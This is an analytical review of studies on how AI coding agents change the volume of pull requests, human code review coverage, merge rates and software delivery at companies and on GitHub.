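| Reviewed by an automated tool (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

By this arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. That assumes both sets of figures start from the same period. The 3.1-fold growth is measured from January–April 2025, but the paper doesn't date the 89%. The result also depends on the 89%, since a starting share of 87% would give a roughly eightfold increase and 91% an elevenfold one. On any of these assumptions, people still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, though that was a smaller share of the total.

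The fall in substantive review is more informative than the final figure of 21%, because silent approval was already common at Google before coding agents. Part of the fall was deliberate, as the company began letting AI tools review and automatically approve some pull requests late in the period. It also deployed pull requests automatically, so code that no person had reviewed could go straight into use.

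At least half of the pull requests without a human review got an automated one, since only 16% of all pull requests lacked automated review. It is uncertain how much protection this gave. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than those from AI agents, and that the agents' suggestions, when adopted, increased code size and complexity more. Developers may have ignored some good advice because it came from a machine, and neither result measures how many serious faults an automated reviewer misses.

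### Where the delay went

The researchers also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, and 22% longer overall. They drew about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

The researchers think this shows that reviewers engaged more with AI-written changes, not that authors had more to fix. Reviewers with a heavy load might also take longer to return to a change after their first comment. The changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture, and the company decided which ones to label, so the comparison can't establish that AI authorship caused the delay.

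Across the company, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025 to a peak near 66 hours. It fell in early 2026, mainly because more pull requests were merged without a substantive human review. For those that did get one, the 90th percentile was about 63 hours before the surge in output, peaked near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

The changes that still received written comments in 2026 may have been the harder ones, which would make that queue look slower than it was. Even so, a manager who watched only the overall time could have thought reviewers had caught up, when in fact fewer changes were reaching them.

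### Quality after the change

The merge rate stayed nearly flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts didn't rise. If lighter review had let through a lot of badly broken code, developers would probably have reverted more changes. The steady merge rate is weaker evidence, because it would also stay steady if reviewers approved code without reading it.

Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, more than any other kind. To test whether AI-written code needed more repair, the researchers checked how often the author of a pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within the following week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests than after others. But new features also followed 4.8 points more often, and the difference between the two figures was far from statistically significant, so these authors were probably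 just busier.

The researchers conclude that quality didn't collapse suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage. Their test covers two weeks at most and misses faults that a colleague repaired. They had no access to the company's issue tracker and didn't measure incidents or how hard the code is to maintain, so they could have missed duplicated code like that in METR's stdlib example. Hao He's separate study of Cursor in open-source projects used a similar design and found a lasting rise in code complexity.

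### How much of the gain came from AI

The doubling is a simple before-and-after count. The researchers' estimates of the effect of AI alone are smaller and vary by method. The estimates below average over all the months after a developer started using AI, so they combine the initial rise with later growth.

| Method | Effect in log points | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic equation | +0.35 | 42% |
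| Adjusted for company-wide changes in each month | +0.20 | 22% |
| Compared only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI (Callaway–Sant'Anna) | +0.16 | 18% |
| Compared with output predicted from months without AI (Borusyak) | +0.13 | 14% |

The last two estimates are not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but they avoid a known problem with the simpler methods. Those methods can compare developers who adopted later with those who adopted early, which distorts the results if the early adopters are still improving.

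The researchers argue that the Callaway–Sant'Anna method underestimates the gain here. Output in early 2026 also rose among developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, and the method treats that rise as growth that would have happened without it. Some of those developers may have been using AI without being recorded. Of the 113 classed as never having adopted it, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. But pressure to meet the target could also have raised everyone's output. The effect is probably positive, but its size is much less certain than the headline doubling suggests.

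Developers also chose when to start, as Google's engineers did with Transform Code. Output was flat in the months before adoption, so the increase probably wasn't part of an earlier trend. It could still have had another cause that began in the same month, such as work on a new product.

Conditions at the company were unusually favourable. Besides its unlimited budget, it had many new repositories, where adoption raised output by about 44%. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant. The researchers therefore regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. However, the strain on reviewers could be greater elsewhere, since a company with a smaller gain in output could also have fewer people to spare for review.

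### Week-to-week evidence from Microsoft

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks without it, adjusting for time spent in code editors and web browsers.

Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39% more with moderate use and 41% more with heavy use. If Copilot caused all of these differences, the average gain across all weeks, including those without it, would be roughly 23% (our calculation). That is within the range of estimates from the other company, although the two studies measure different things. Even in weeks without Copilot, Microsoft's engineers could still benefit from what they had learned by using it.

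The increase was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so engineers were probably not just splitting up their work. Using Copilot in Word or Teams predicted almost no change in pull requests, so a burst of enthusiasm for AI probably doesn't explain the increase either. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may still have used Copilot more in weeks when their tasks were easier or they were more motivated. All three researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

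Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot more, so they don't seem to have made time for writing code by reviewing less. But the researchers counted reviews without measuring how thorough they were, so an increase in silent approvals would produce the same result. They also left out pull requests still open after 28 days, which would hide part of any growing backlog.

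*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a later Microsoft study, covers agents that developers run from the command line, which Heilman's data did not include. It reports that engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used these tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. Heilman and colleagues warn that days of use largely track days spent coding, so the 50% may partly reflect fuller working weeks.

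## Code written and software delivered across many companies

The studies of Microsoft's engineers and of the company whose output doubled both counted pull requests, so they can't show whether customers received more finished software. A single feature, such as a new refund page for an online shop, might take two pull requests or twelve. Two larger studies have tried to measure finished software, one using companies' own task lists and the other using the releases that developers publish.

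### Finished tasks at more than 700 companies

In October 2026, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two doctoral students in economics at Harvard, reported results based on data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the data cover more than 700,000 employees of over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026 and include 300 million events such as commits and pull requests. They also include records from Jira and similar tools, where companies list tasks ("Issues") and larger features ("Epics") and mark them as finished.

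According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton used AI usage records and GitHub activity to work out when each company adopted autocomplete tools or agents. They then used difference-in-differences to compare companies that adopted the tools at different times.

| Measure | Change after companies adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
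| Pull requests | +23% |
| Issues and Epics completed | No statistically significant change |
| Average time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% (7.03 to 10.48 days) |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Total employment | No statistically significant change |

The times in days come from TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The article's opening summary applies the 49% figure to comments, but its body applies it to the time before a merge, as other accounts do.

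Companies could still have completed slightly more tasks, since a small increase can fall within the margin of error. They probably weren't completing the same number of bigger tasks, because Chen and Stratton found no change in task size or complexity.

If employment stayed flat while the share of reviewers rose by 14%, pull requests per reviewer rose by only about 8%, compared with a doubling at the company that doubled its output. The typical company in the Harvard study therefore seems to have had a smaller increase in volume, and its reviewers sent more of the work back.

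The increase in comments is harder to interpret, because AI tools write some of them. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI for some code review, and it produced 23% of review comments. If the 35% increase includes AI comments and there were none earlier, a set of pull requests similar to one that used to receive 100 comments now receives 135, of which people write about 104. The rise in pull requests sent back is better evidence of extra human work, because Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) attributes those decisions to human reviewers.

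### Whether the delay explains the missing features

Chen and Stratton conclude that "code review becomes the bottleneck". In their data, pull requests take longer to merge, but a delay alone can't hold down the amount of completed work for long. Suppose a company opens 100 pull requests a week and merges each after seven days, then starts opening 123 a week and merging each after ten and a half days. The extra work arrives three and a half days late, but from then on the company merges 123 a week. It also has about 184 pull requests open at any time instead of 100, which burdens everyone who has to keep track of them.

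Completed tasks could stay flat while developers open more pull requests for several reasons. The company might abandon more pull requests, or the number left open might grow every month. Each task might take more pull requests to finish, or the extra ones might be for work that nobody listed in Jira. Review could also slow delivery by leaving reviewers less time for their own tasks, which they usually have.

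*Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier analysis by Chen and Stratton, hints at where time saved on coding goes. It used the descriptions of about 17 million Jira issues from 500 Jellyfish clients that had agreed to take part in research. Before AI, 54% of a worker's monthly tasks were ones that AI could readily help with, such as tidying up existing code. That share rose by one percentage point after companies adopted Copilot or Cursor. Faster coding had apparently led to slightly more coding, with no shift towards planning or design. The analysis covered only interactive tools, and Chen and Stratton warned that autonomous agents might have very different effects.

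By the end of the October study, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, so few companies without them remained for comparison in the final months. Many adopters were also still learning to use the tools. Infobae reports that Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to ease if AI-written code improves enough to need less checking, though they saw no sign of this in their data.

### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

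Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured what happened at each stage from writing code to publishing a release. They combined data on the developers' activity in public projects with Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use, and recognised users of other tools by traces in the code, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier, who had opened a pull request on the corresponding date and had been about as active in the preceding 12 weeks. They matched on activity so that a busy period that happened to begin at adoption would not be mistaken for an effect of the tool. They chose developers from a year earlier because many who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately.

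Researchers call this method a matched event study. The estimated effect is the percentage change in the adopter's output minus the change in her match's. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimentation had passed:

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
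| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The gains shrink at almost every step. Autonomous agents are a partial exception, because they open pull requests themselves.

To check for bias, the researchers applied the same method to people who had started using Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters made about 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase arose because busy developers are more likely to adopt new tools, the same bias would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

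In the headline result, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Those totals add up effects from different groups of developers, including people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025. The 180% includes autonomous agents but the 30% doesn't, because the researchers didn't calculate the agents' effect on releases, as MIT Sloan also points out. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by about 145%, still far more than releases.

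The release figures also cover fewer people. The method measures change from a starting level, so it leaves out anyone who hadn't published a release in the weeks before adoption. Among Claude Code users, this cut the sample from 17,346 developers for commits to 2,800 for releases. People who publish releases are probably more active than average, and AI raised commits less for active developers. Some of the gap between the increases in commits and releases may therefore come from comparing different people. That can't explain the whole gap, since even the most active quarter of developers made 62% more commits with interactive agents.

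The percentages are also averages of each person's change, which give occasional users as much weight as full-time developers. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. A company can't apply the 109% to its total output, and comparing it directly with Chen and Stratton's 20% increase in commits would be misleading.

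### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues summarize the shrinkage using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, enough of one input can largely replace the other. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so a large supply of code does little to make up for a shortage of people to check it, combine it and decide what to do with it.

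With their estimates, the gain at the next stage is

*G* = (0.75·*A*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows and *G* is the factor by which the next stage's output grows if people put in the same effort as before. Suppose a team finishes 100 changes a week:

| Code supplied to the team | Changes finished at an elasticity of 0.25 | Changes finished at an elasticity of 1 |
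|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 100 |
| Twice as much | 143 | 168 |
| Ten times as much | 159 | 562 |
| Unlimited | 159 | Unlimited |

At 0.25, doubling the code gives the team 43% more finished changes, and no amount of code can give it more than 59%.

The researchers call their model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive. They fitted the model to the results for autocomplete alone and assumed the same elasticity at every stage. They chose 0.25 because it best reproduces the shrinkage, so it is not separate evidence of what causes the shrinkage.

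The model does not separate code review from other human effort at each stage, which includes coordination and design decisions. With interactive agents, lines changed rise more than eightfold while pull requests rise by 65%, so much of the shrinkage in gains comes before a colleague would normally look at the code. AI tools tend to write wordy code, which could explain part of this, and developers may discard much of what they generate. Review by others could explain some of the later drop, from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases, but so could unfinished features or a fixed release schedule. Many public projects also have only one developer, with nobody else to review the code.

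Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), a vendor's blog post, nevertheless presents the study as confirming that review is the limiting factor. It also attributes the 741% increase in code to autonomous agents, but that figure is for interactive agents.

### More apps without more use

Public GitHub projects include a lot of software that nobody intended to sell or distribute widely, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000 after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

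Total use didn't rise with the number of apps. In the three marketplaces with usage data, the total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months was flat or falling. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the additional apps mostly aren't reaching users. But if the number of apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third. Some of the new apps could also suit a few people very well without adding to total use.

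The researchers can't tell whether the new apps were poor or people had no more attention to give. A shortage of reviewers would not explain either well, since these apps had already been published. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for internal use. Quartz (2026) notes that recently written code may still be weeks or months from release.

### Figures from companies that sell the tools

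Many articles claim that teams using AI merge 98% more pull requests but take 91% longer to review them. The figures come from a 2025 report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, though some websites credit them to LinearB, a similar company. Faros AI compared heavy and light use of AI in its customers' data. Teams that use AI heavily may also be growing faster or facing tighter deadlines, which could explain some of the difference. The report also found that pull requests were 154% larger, which could lengthen reviews whether or not AI wrote the code.

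Jellyfish's figures also come from its own customers. Its report *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation* describes combining customers' code records with data from task lists and AI tools. Platform Engineering (2026) reports that engineers at companies with full AI adoption merged about twice as many pull requests a week as those at companies with none, and that the median time from first commit to merge was about 24% shorter. The shorter time seems to contradict the 49% longer wait that Chen and Stratton found in data from the same vendor.

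Both results can be true. Jellyfish measures from the first commit, so its figure includes coding time, which AI may shorten. It also compares companies with different levels of adoption, while Chen and Stratton track changes after a company adopts agents. Finally, Jellyfish reports a median, which a few very slow pull requests barely affect. For example, if five pull requests take 1, 1, 2, 3 and 28 days, and five later ones take 0.5, 1, 1.5, 4 and 45 days, the median falls by 25%, from 2 days to 1.5, while the average rises by 49%, from 7 days to 10.4.

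CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code whenever a developer changes it. The company analysed 28 million of these runs across thousands of teams, and O'Reilly summarised the results. The number of runs rose by 59%, but runs on the main branch, which holds a project's accepted code, fell by 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how much of the change AI caused. They do suggest that failed builds and tests delay some code, and that adding reviewers wouldn't fix those delays.

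In a University of Chicago study of Cursor's agent, companies that made the agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than similar companies without it, and reverts didn't rise significantly in the short run, according to LeadDev. The study compared 24 companies with the agent to only eight without it, and it counted merged code rather than finished features.

### The dispute over review as the bottleneck

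IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* cites a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, 85% of whom agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. But according to the same GitLab report, work waits at compliance, security scanning, deployment and incident response. "Validating" could refer to several of these steps, and GitLab sells tools for many of them.

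*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that mandatory human review will become the next limit on software delivery, so AI agents should take over reviewing. If a different stage limits delivery, a company that followed this advice would give up human checks without delivering more software.

Work that happens before coding may limit how much software companies deliver. Jellyfish, commenting on a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's study, listed requirements, design decisions and coordination between teams among the possible limits, along with review, testing and deployment. If a company's managers decide on 20 new features a month, faster coding won't produce 30. Jellyfish also suggested that companies might be using AI mainly for low-risk maintenance, or that its benefits might take longer to appear.

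Steps after approval may also limit how much software a company delivers. Some companies collect approved changes and release them together, perhaps once a month after a final round of testing. If reviewers approve 50 changes a month and testers can handle only 40, the backlog grows by ten changes a month. Faster review would make the backlog grow faster without getting more changes released.

Fixed release dates matter less if each release can hold any number of changes. With a release every 28 days, approving changes three and a half days sooner would get about one in eight into an earlier release, while the rest would go out on the same day as before. Demirer and colleagues use releases to measure output, which is a weakness because a monthly schedule produces 12 releases a year whether each contains five changes or fifty.

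Chen and Stratton's measure of waiting time ends at the merge, so it leaves out any wait before release. It also combines time spent waiting for a reviewer, reading the code, revising it and running tests.

To find the bottleneck, researchers would need to record when each change was opened, first reviewed, approved, merged and released to users, and which task it served. If review were the bottleneck, changes would pile up before approval and later stages would have spare capacity, whereas a bottleneck at release would cause approved changes to pile up.

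A company could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing some teams to get more review time and others to release daily, and leaving the rest as they were. If the teams with more review time completed more features, review had been holding them back. If they only approved changes faster while the teams releasing daily delivered more, the company should fix its release process before cutting back on review.

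## Merge rates and scrutiny of pull requests opened by agents

Companies rarely publish when each change was opened, reviewed and merged, but GitHub shows this for every public project, along with which accounts commented on or approved the change. Researchers have used these records to measure how often projects accept agents' pull requests and how many people look at them first.

### The AIDev dataset

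Much of this research uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presented the first version, with 456,535 pull requests up to June 22, 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) extended it to 932,791, up to August 1, 2025. The collection includes comments, reviews and edits for a subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks or "likes").

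Li and colleagues identified agents' pull requests on GitHub by the traces the agents leave. Devin has its own account, while Codex, Copilot and Cursor use branches whose names start with the tool's name. Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude as co-author. The search misses pull requests if a developer renamed the branch or deleted the line. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that a subset of the data contains 21,799 pull requests by Codex and only 459 by Claude Code, so any average for "agents" in that subset mostly describes Codex in the summer of 2025.

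AIDev also leaves out private projects, where agents can be even harder to recognise. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a fintech startup whose agents work through employees' accounts, so the agents' work is recorded under a person's name. Public data can have the same problem. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked AIDev's comparison sample of human-written pull requests and removed 1,044, about one in six, that bots or agents had made.

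### Merge rates by agent

The table covers projects with more than 500 stars, as of June 22, 2025. Li and colleagues reported the merged and rejected shares, and the "still open" and "merged, of those decided" columns are calculated from those shares.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Still open | Merged, of those decided | Median hours to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6,628 | 77% | 7% | 83% | 3.9 |
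| OpenAI Codex | 2,686 | 65% | 13% | 75% | 0.3 |
| Claude Code | 101 | 53% | 15% | 62% | 6.9 |
| Cursor | 144 | 51% | 27% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Devin | 2,729 | 49% | 3% | 50% | 2.2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,462 | 38% | 30% | 54% | 17.2 |

Pull requests opened by people had a higher merge rate than those opened by any agent, but the ranking of the agents depends on whether open pull requests are counted. Copilot has the lowest merge rate when they are included but ranks above Devin when they are excluded. GitHub had introduced the Copilot agent only five weeks before the data ended, so many projects may not yet have decided whether to merge its pull requests.

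The early cut-off also makes agents look faster. Codex came out in mid-May, so a Codex pull request that took two months to merge couldn't be counted among the merged ones, while an equally slow human's pull request opened in January could.

Agents did best on documentation. Projects merged 89% of Codex's documentation changes and 86% of Claude Code's, compared with 77% of people's, although Claude Code's figure is based on only 14 pull requests. On new features, bug fixes and performance improvements, agents' merge rates were generally well below people's. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests and 8% of people's, which raises Codex's overall merge rate. Without documentation, Codex's rate falls to about 59% while the human rate stays at 77%, so the gap grows from 12 points to 18.

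### When the tool opens the pull request

Li and colleagues compare these rates with benchmark scores above 70% and see signs of a gap in quality. Some of the gap could instead come from when each tool opens a pull request. Copilot's agent opens one before finishing the work, which then takes a median of 13 minutes. Developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, so they can look at a result before anyone else sees it.

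Suppose developers give two tools the same 100 tasks, and each tool gets 60 right. The first tool opens a pull request at the start of every task. Developers merge the 60 good changes and close the other 40, so its merge rate is 60%. The second tool shows developers its result first and opens a pull request only if they approve. They reject 40 results and merge nearly all of the 60 pull requests it opens, so its merge rate is close to 100%. The tools are equally good, but their merge rates differ because GitHub has no record of the second tool's 40 failures.

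Somebody had to judge those 40 failures in both cases. With the first tool, the project's reviewers may have to do it, and with the second, the developer does it before opening a pull request. Time to merge is ambiguous for the same reason. Codex's pull requests had a median time to merge of 18 minutes, and Li and colleagues worried that reviewers might be approving them too quickly, but some developers may have read the code before they opened the pull request.

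A merge rate can also be low when all the code is good. A developer who asks an agent for four versions of a change and merges the best one has a merge rate of 25%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a hand-labelled sample by Ehsani and colleagues in which duplicates were one of the main reasons for rejection.

### Claude Code compared with its own users

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by matching pull requests from the same developers. It compared 567 pull requests marked as generated with Claude Code, from between February 24 and April 30, 2025, with 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without an agent, going back as far as April 2024 where necessary. The sample covered 157 projects, each with at least ten stars.

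Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others, a statistically significant difference. The median time to merge was about an hour for both.

The 83.8% merge rate is far above the 53% in Li's table, partly because Watanabe and colleagues excluded pull requests that were still open. They also dropped 176 for which they couldn't find enough comparable human work by the same developer. That would have removed many newcomers. Regular contributors know better what a project will accept, and they may have permission to merge their own changes. Li's figure comes from only 101 pull requests in more popular projects.

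Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of those from Claude Code had a single commit, compared with 58.5% of the others. Watanabe and colleagues count single-commit pull requests as accepted without revision. But the developer could have corrected Claude's code before opening the pull request, and a single commit is not evidence that a reviewer read the code.

The remaining 214 Claude Code pull requests were revised before merging. Of these, 102 received bug fixes, or about one in five of all the merged Claude Code pull requests. These fixes are better evidence of checking than the merge rate, though they don't show how many bugs were missed. Claude helped write the revisions in 41% of the revised pull requests.

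Projects rejected 92 of the Claude Code pull requests, 59 of them without explanation. For the other 33, the most common reason was that the team had chosen a different solution, which accounted for 11. Five existed only to run automated checks, four had faults in their design or code, and three were too large. One developer withdrew a change because of doubts about Claude's output.

In Watanabe and colleagues' study, 64% of rejections were unexplained, so the data can't support their conclusion that most rejections came from the project's circumstances rather than flaws in the code. In another study summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Hindi and colleagues found that functional failures were the most common problem in rejected agent pull requests that had review comments, but most rejected agent pull requests had no comments on the code.

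Size could also explain some of the difference in merge rates between Claude Code's pull requests and those its users wrote themselves. Claude Code's added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for its users'. In a sample of merged pull requests, 40% of Claude Code's served more than one purpose, compared with 12% of its users'. Destefanis and colleagues, also cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent they studied. Reviewers may have good reason to turn down large changes, or may not have time to review them.

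### The claim that 61% receive no review

Several later papers cite a paper by Duma and colleagues, for the EASE 2026 software engineering conference, for the finding that most pull requests opened by agents receive no review. The paper covers all 33,596 pull requests in a subset of the AIDev dataset, whether merged, rejected or still open. The 61% that received no review is therefore a share of all these pull requests, not the share that projects merged without review. Duma and colleagues also compared agents with people in projects that had pull requests from both.

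| Who commented | All agent pull requests (33,596) | Agents, shared projects (9,616) | People, shared projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI agents only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI agents | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |

"No review" here means no comments, so a silent approval counts as no review. Duma and colleagues also appear to have left out comments on particular lines and formal verdicts, which AIDev stores separately from general discussion comments. They analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. If so, a pull request with ten comments on particular lines and none in the general discussion would count as unreviewed.

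The error from missing line comments can't be very large. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) mentions an analysis of AIDev's line comments, which came from 3,177 pull requests. Even if none of these pull requests had discussion comments, counting their line comments would only lower the 61% to 52%. Counting formal verdicts could lower it further.

The comparison within projects that had both agent and human pull requests matters more. People commented on 30% of the agents' pull requests there and 31% of the human-written ones, so authorship made almost no difference to whether people commented. In the projects without human-written pull requests for comparison, 74% of the agents' pull requests had no comments. These projects are probably less popular and have fewer reviewers, and the 61% may reflect that more than how people treat AI-written code. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the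 size or difficulty of the changes.

On agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues couldn't reliably separate real criticism in the remaining comments from remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). A comment is therefore only weak evidence that somebody read the code.

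When people do review AI-written code, it can take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. At the company that doubled its output, however, AI-labelled changes received more comments but went through no extra rounds.

The automated reviewers often come from the same company as the agent. Li and colleagues found that GitHub's reviewing bot did 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. They suggest that a reviewer from the same provider may miss the kinds of mistakes the agent tends to make, though they didn't test this.

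### Approval by someone else

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's were merged with no human review. Amplifying, which tracks agents on GitHub, reports a higher figure for agents, 54.5%, in July and August 2026. Its sample has only 268 merged pull requests, and it pools them, so busy projects count for more than they would in an average across projects.

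When a person reviews an agent's change, that person may be the one who prompted the agent. *3100 Opinions* reports that if such reviews count as independent, independent review has become more common than it was for human-written changes, and that if they don't, it has fallen sharply. GitHub's records don't show how closely the prompter followed the agent's work, so they can't be used to determine which description is right.

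*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) traces 1,059 agent pull requests, nearly all by Devin, and 953 human ones through five projects. For every 100 pull requests, its percentages work out roughly as follows:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by another account | 35 | 53 |
| Merged after that approval | 33 | 51 |
| Merged without it | 8 | 29 |
| Merged in total | 41 | 80 |

Once approved, agents' and people's changes were merged at the same rate. Over half of the 39-point gap came from changes that no other account had approved. In this group, human authors merged 88% of their own changes. Devin has its own account, so the other account that approved its work could belong to the person who gave it the task.

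Airbyte, one of the five projects, merged 152 of 162 human pull requests, although someone other than the author had approved only 17 of the 162. It merged 71 of 169 agent pull requests, nearly all after approval. The higher merge rate there went with less independent approval, so it was not a sign of more careful work. At crewAI, another project, identical deletions were merged under a person's name but stalled under a bot's.

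An agent's pull request may also stall because nobody takes responsibility for it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that open-source projects' policies on AI contributions now tend to require a human to be involved and accountable.

### LinearB's company data

LinearB sells software that measures engineering teams and automates parts of code review. Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* draws on 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. Teams merged 84.4% of manual pull requests within 30 days, but only 32.7% of those opened by agents. Using a fixed window prevents recent pull requests that are still waiting for a decision from distorting the rates.

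The human rate is close to the 83% for decided pull requests in Li's table. The agents' rate is lower, perhaps because LinearB's agent category includes only pull requests that an agent opened by itself. Pull requests that a developer opened after using an AI tool go in a separate "AI-assisted" category. The agent category may therefore contain many pull requests that nobody had approved before they were opened, like those of the first tool in the example.

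| 75th percentile | Agent | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes until review starts | 1,055 | 496 | 201 |
| Minutes from start of review to merge | 382 | 194 | 252 |
| Lines changed | 293 | 408 | 157 |

LinearB reports that pull requests opened by agents wait 5.3 times as long for review as unassisted ones. The agents' wait of 1,055 minutes is the time from 4 p.m. to 9:35 the next morning, so the ratio could partly reflect whether reviewers pick up a change the same day or leave it overnight.

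LinearB's web page for the report instead says that AI pull requests wait 4.6 times longer and go through review twice as fast. The report's figures don't support the second claim, since agents' pull requests took longer to review than unassisted ones.

The report itself suggests that agents' pull requests wait so much longer than people's because they often have no owner pushing to get them merged and because companies often give agents low-priority work. Both would also lower the merge rate without making the code any worse. These explanations are more convincing than the one in *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, a LinearB blog post in which Pearson blames overworked reviewers, since a shortage of reviewers would delay people's pull requests too.

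LinearB's later analysis, for 2026, covers 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. It gives 30-day merge rates of 79% for autonomous agents and 92% for human-only work. The 79% and the earlier 32.7% probably cover different groups, so the difference between them may not show an improvement. ETN, a Finnish trade publication, reports that the 79% applies to the best-performing organisations and that weaker ones merged only 37%.

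In the first report, the top tenth of organisations already merged more than 71% of agents' pull requests, while the bottom 40% merged less than 42%. The best organisations may have improved somewhat since then, but the later sample is much smaller, and LinearB's customers may have changed. These figures imply that most organisations in the first report did better than the overall 32.7%, which suggests that a few organisations with many abandoned pull requests lowered the overall rate.

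### What a merge rate can tell a team

The developer in the example reached nearly 100% by discarding 40 bad results. She could also have reached 100% by opening and merging all 100 pull requests without reading them, which would have put 40 faulty changes into the codebase. A high merge rate therefore doesn't show whether anyone selected the changes carefully. It also doesn't measure how much of the merged code will later need rewriting.

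A low merge rate is reasonable evidence that a team is opening many pull requests it doesn't use. This may be a problem if reviewers have to read them all, but it may just reflect low-effort experimentation if the developer closes them within minutes. To tell which, the team would have to check who closed them and why, and most projects don't record the reason.

Merge rates are more useful for tracking one tool in one setting, as long as it keeps opening pull requests the same way and getting the same kind of work. In LinearB's data, Devin's merge rate rose from April 2025, while the rate for manual pull requests stayed at 80% to 82%. Teams probably found more of Devin's work worth merging, but they may also have learned to give it easier tasks.

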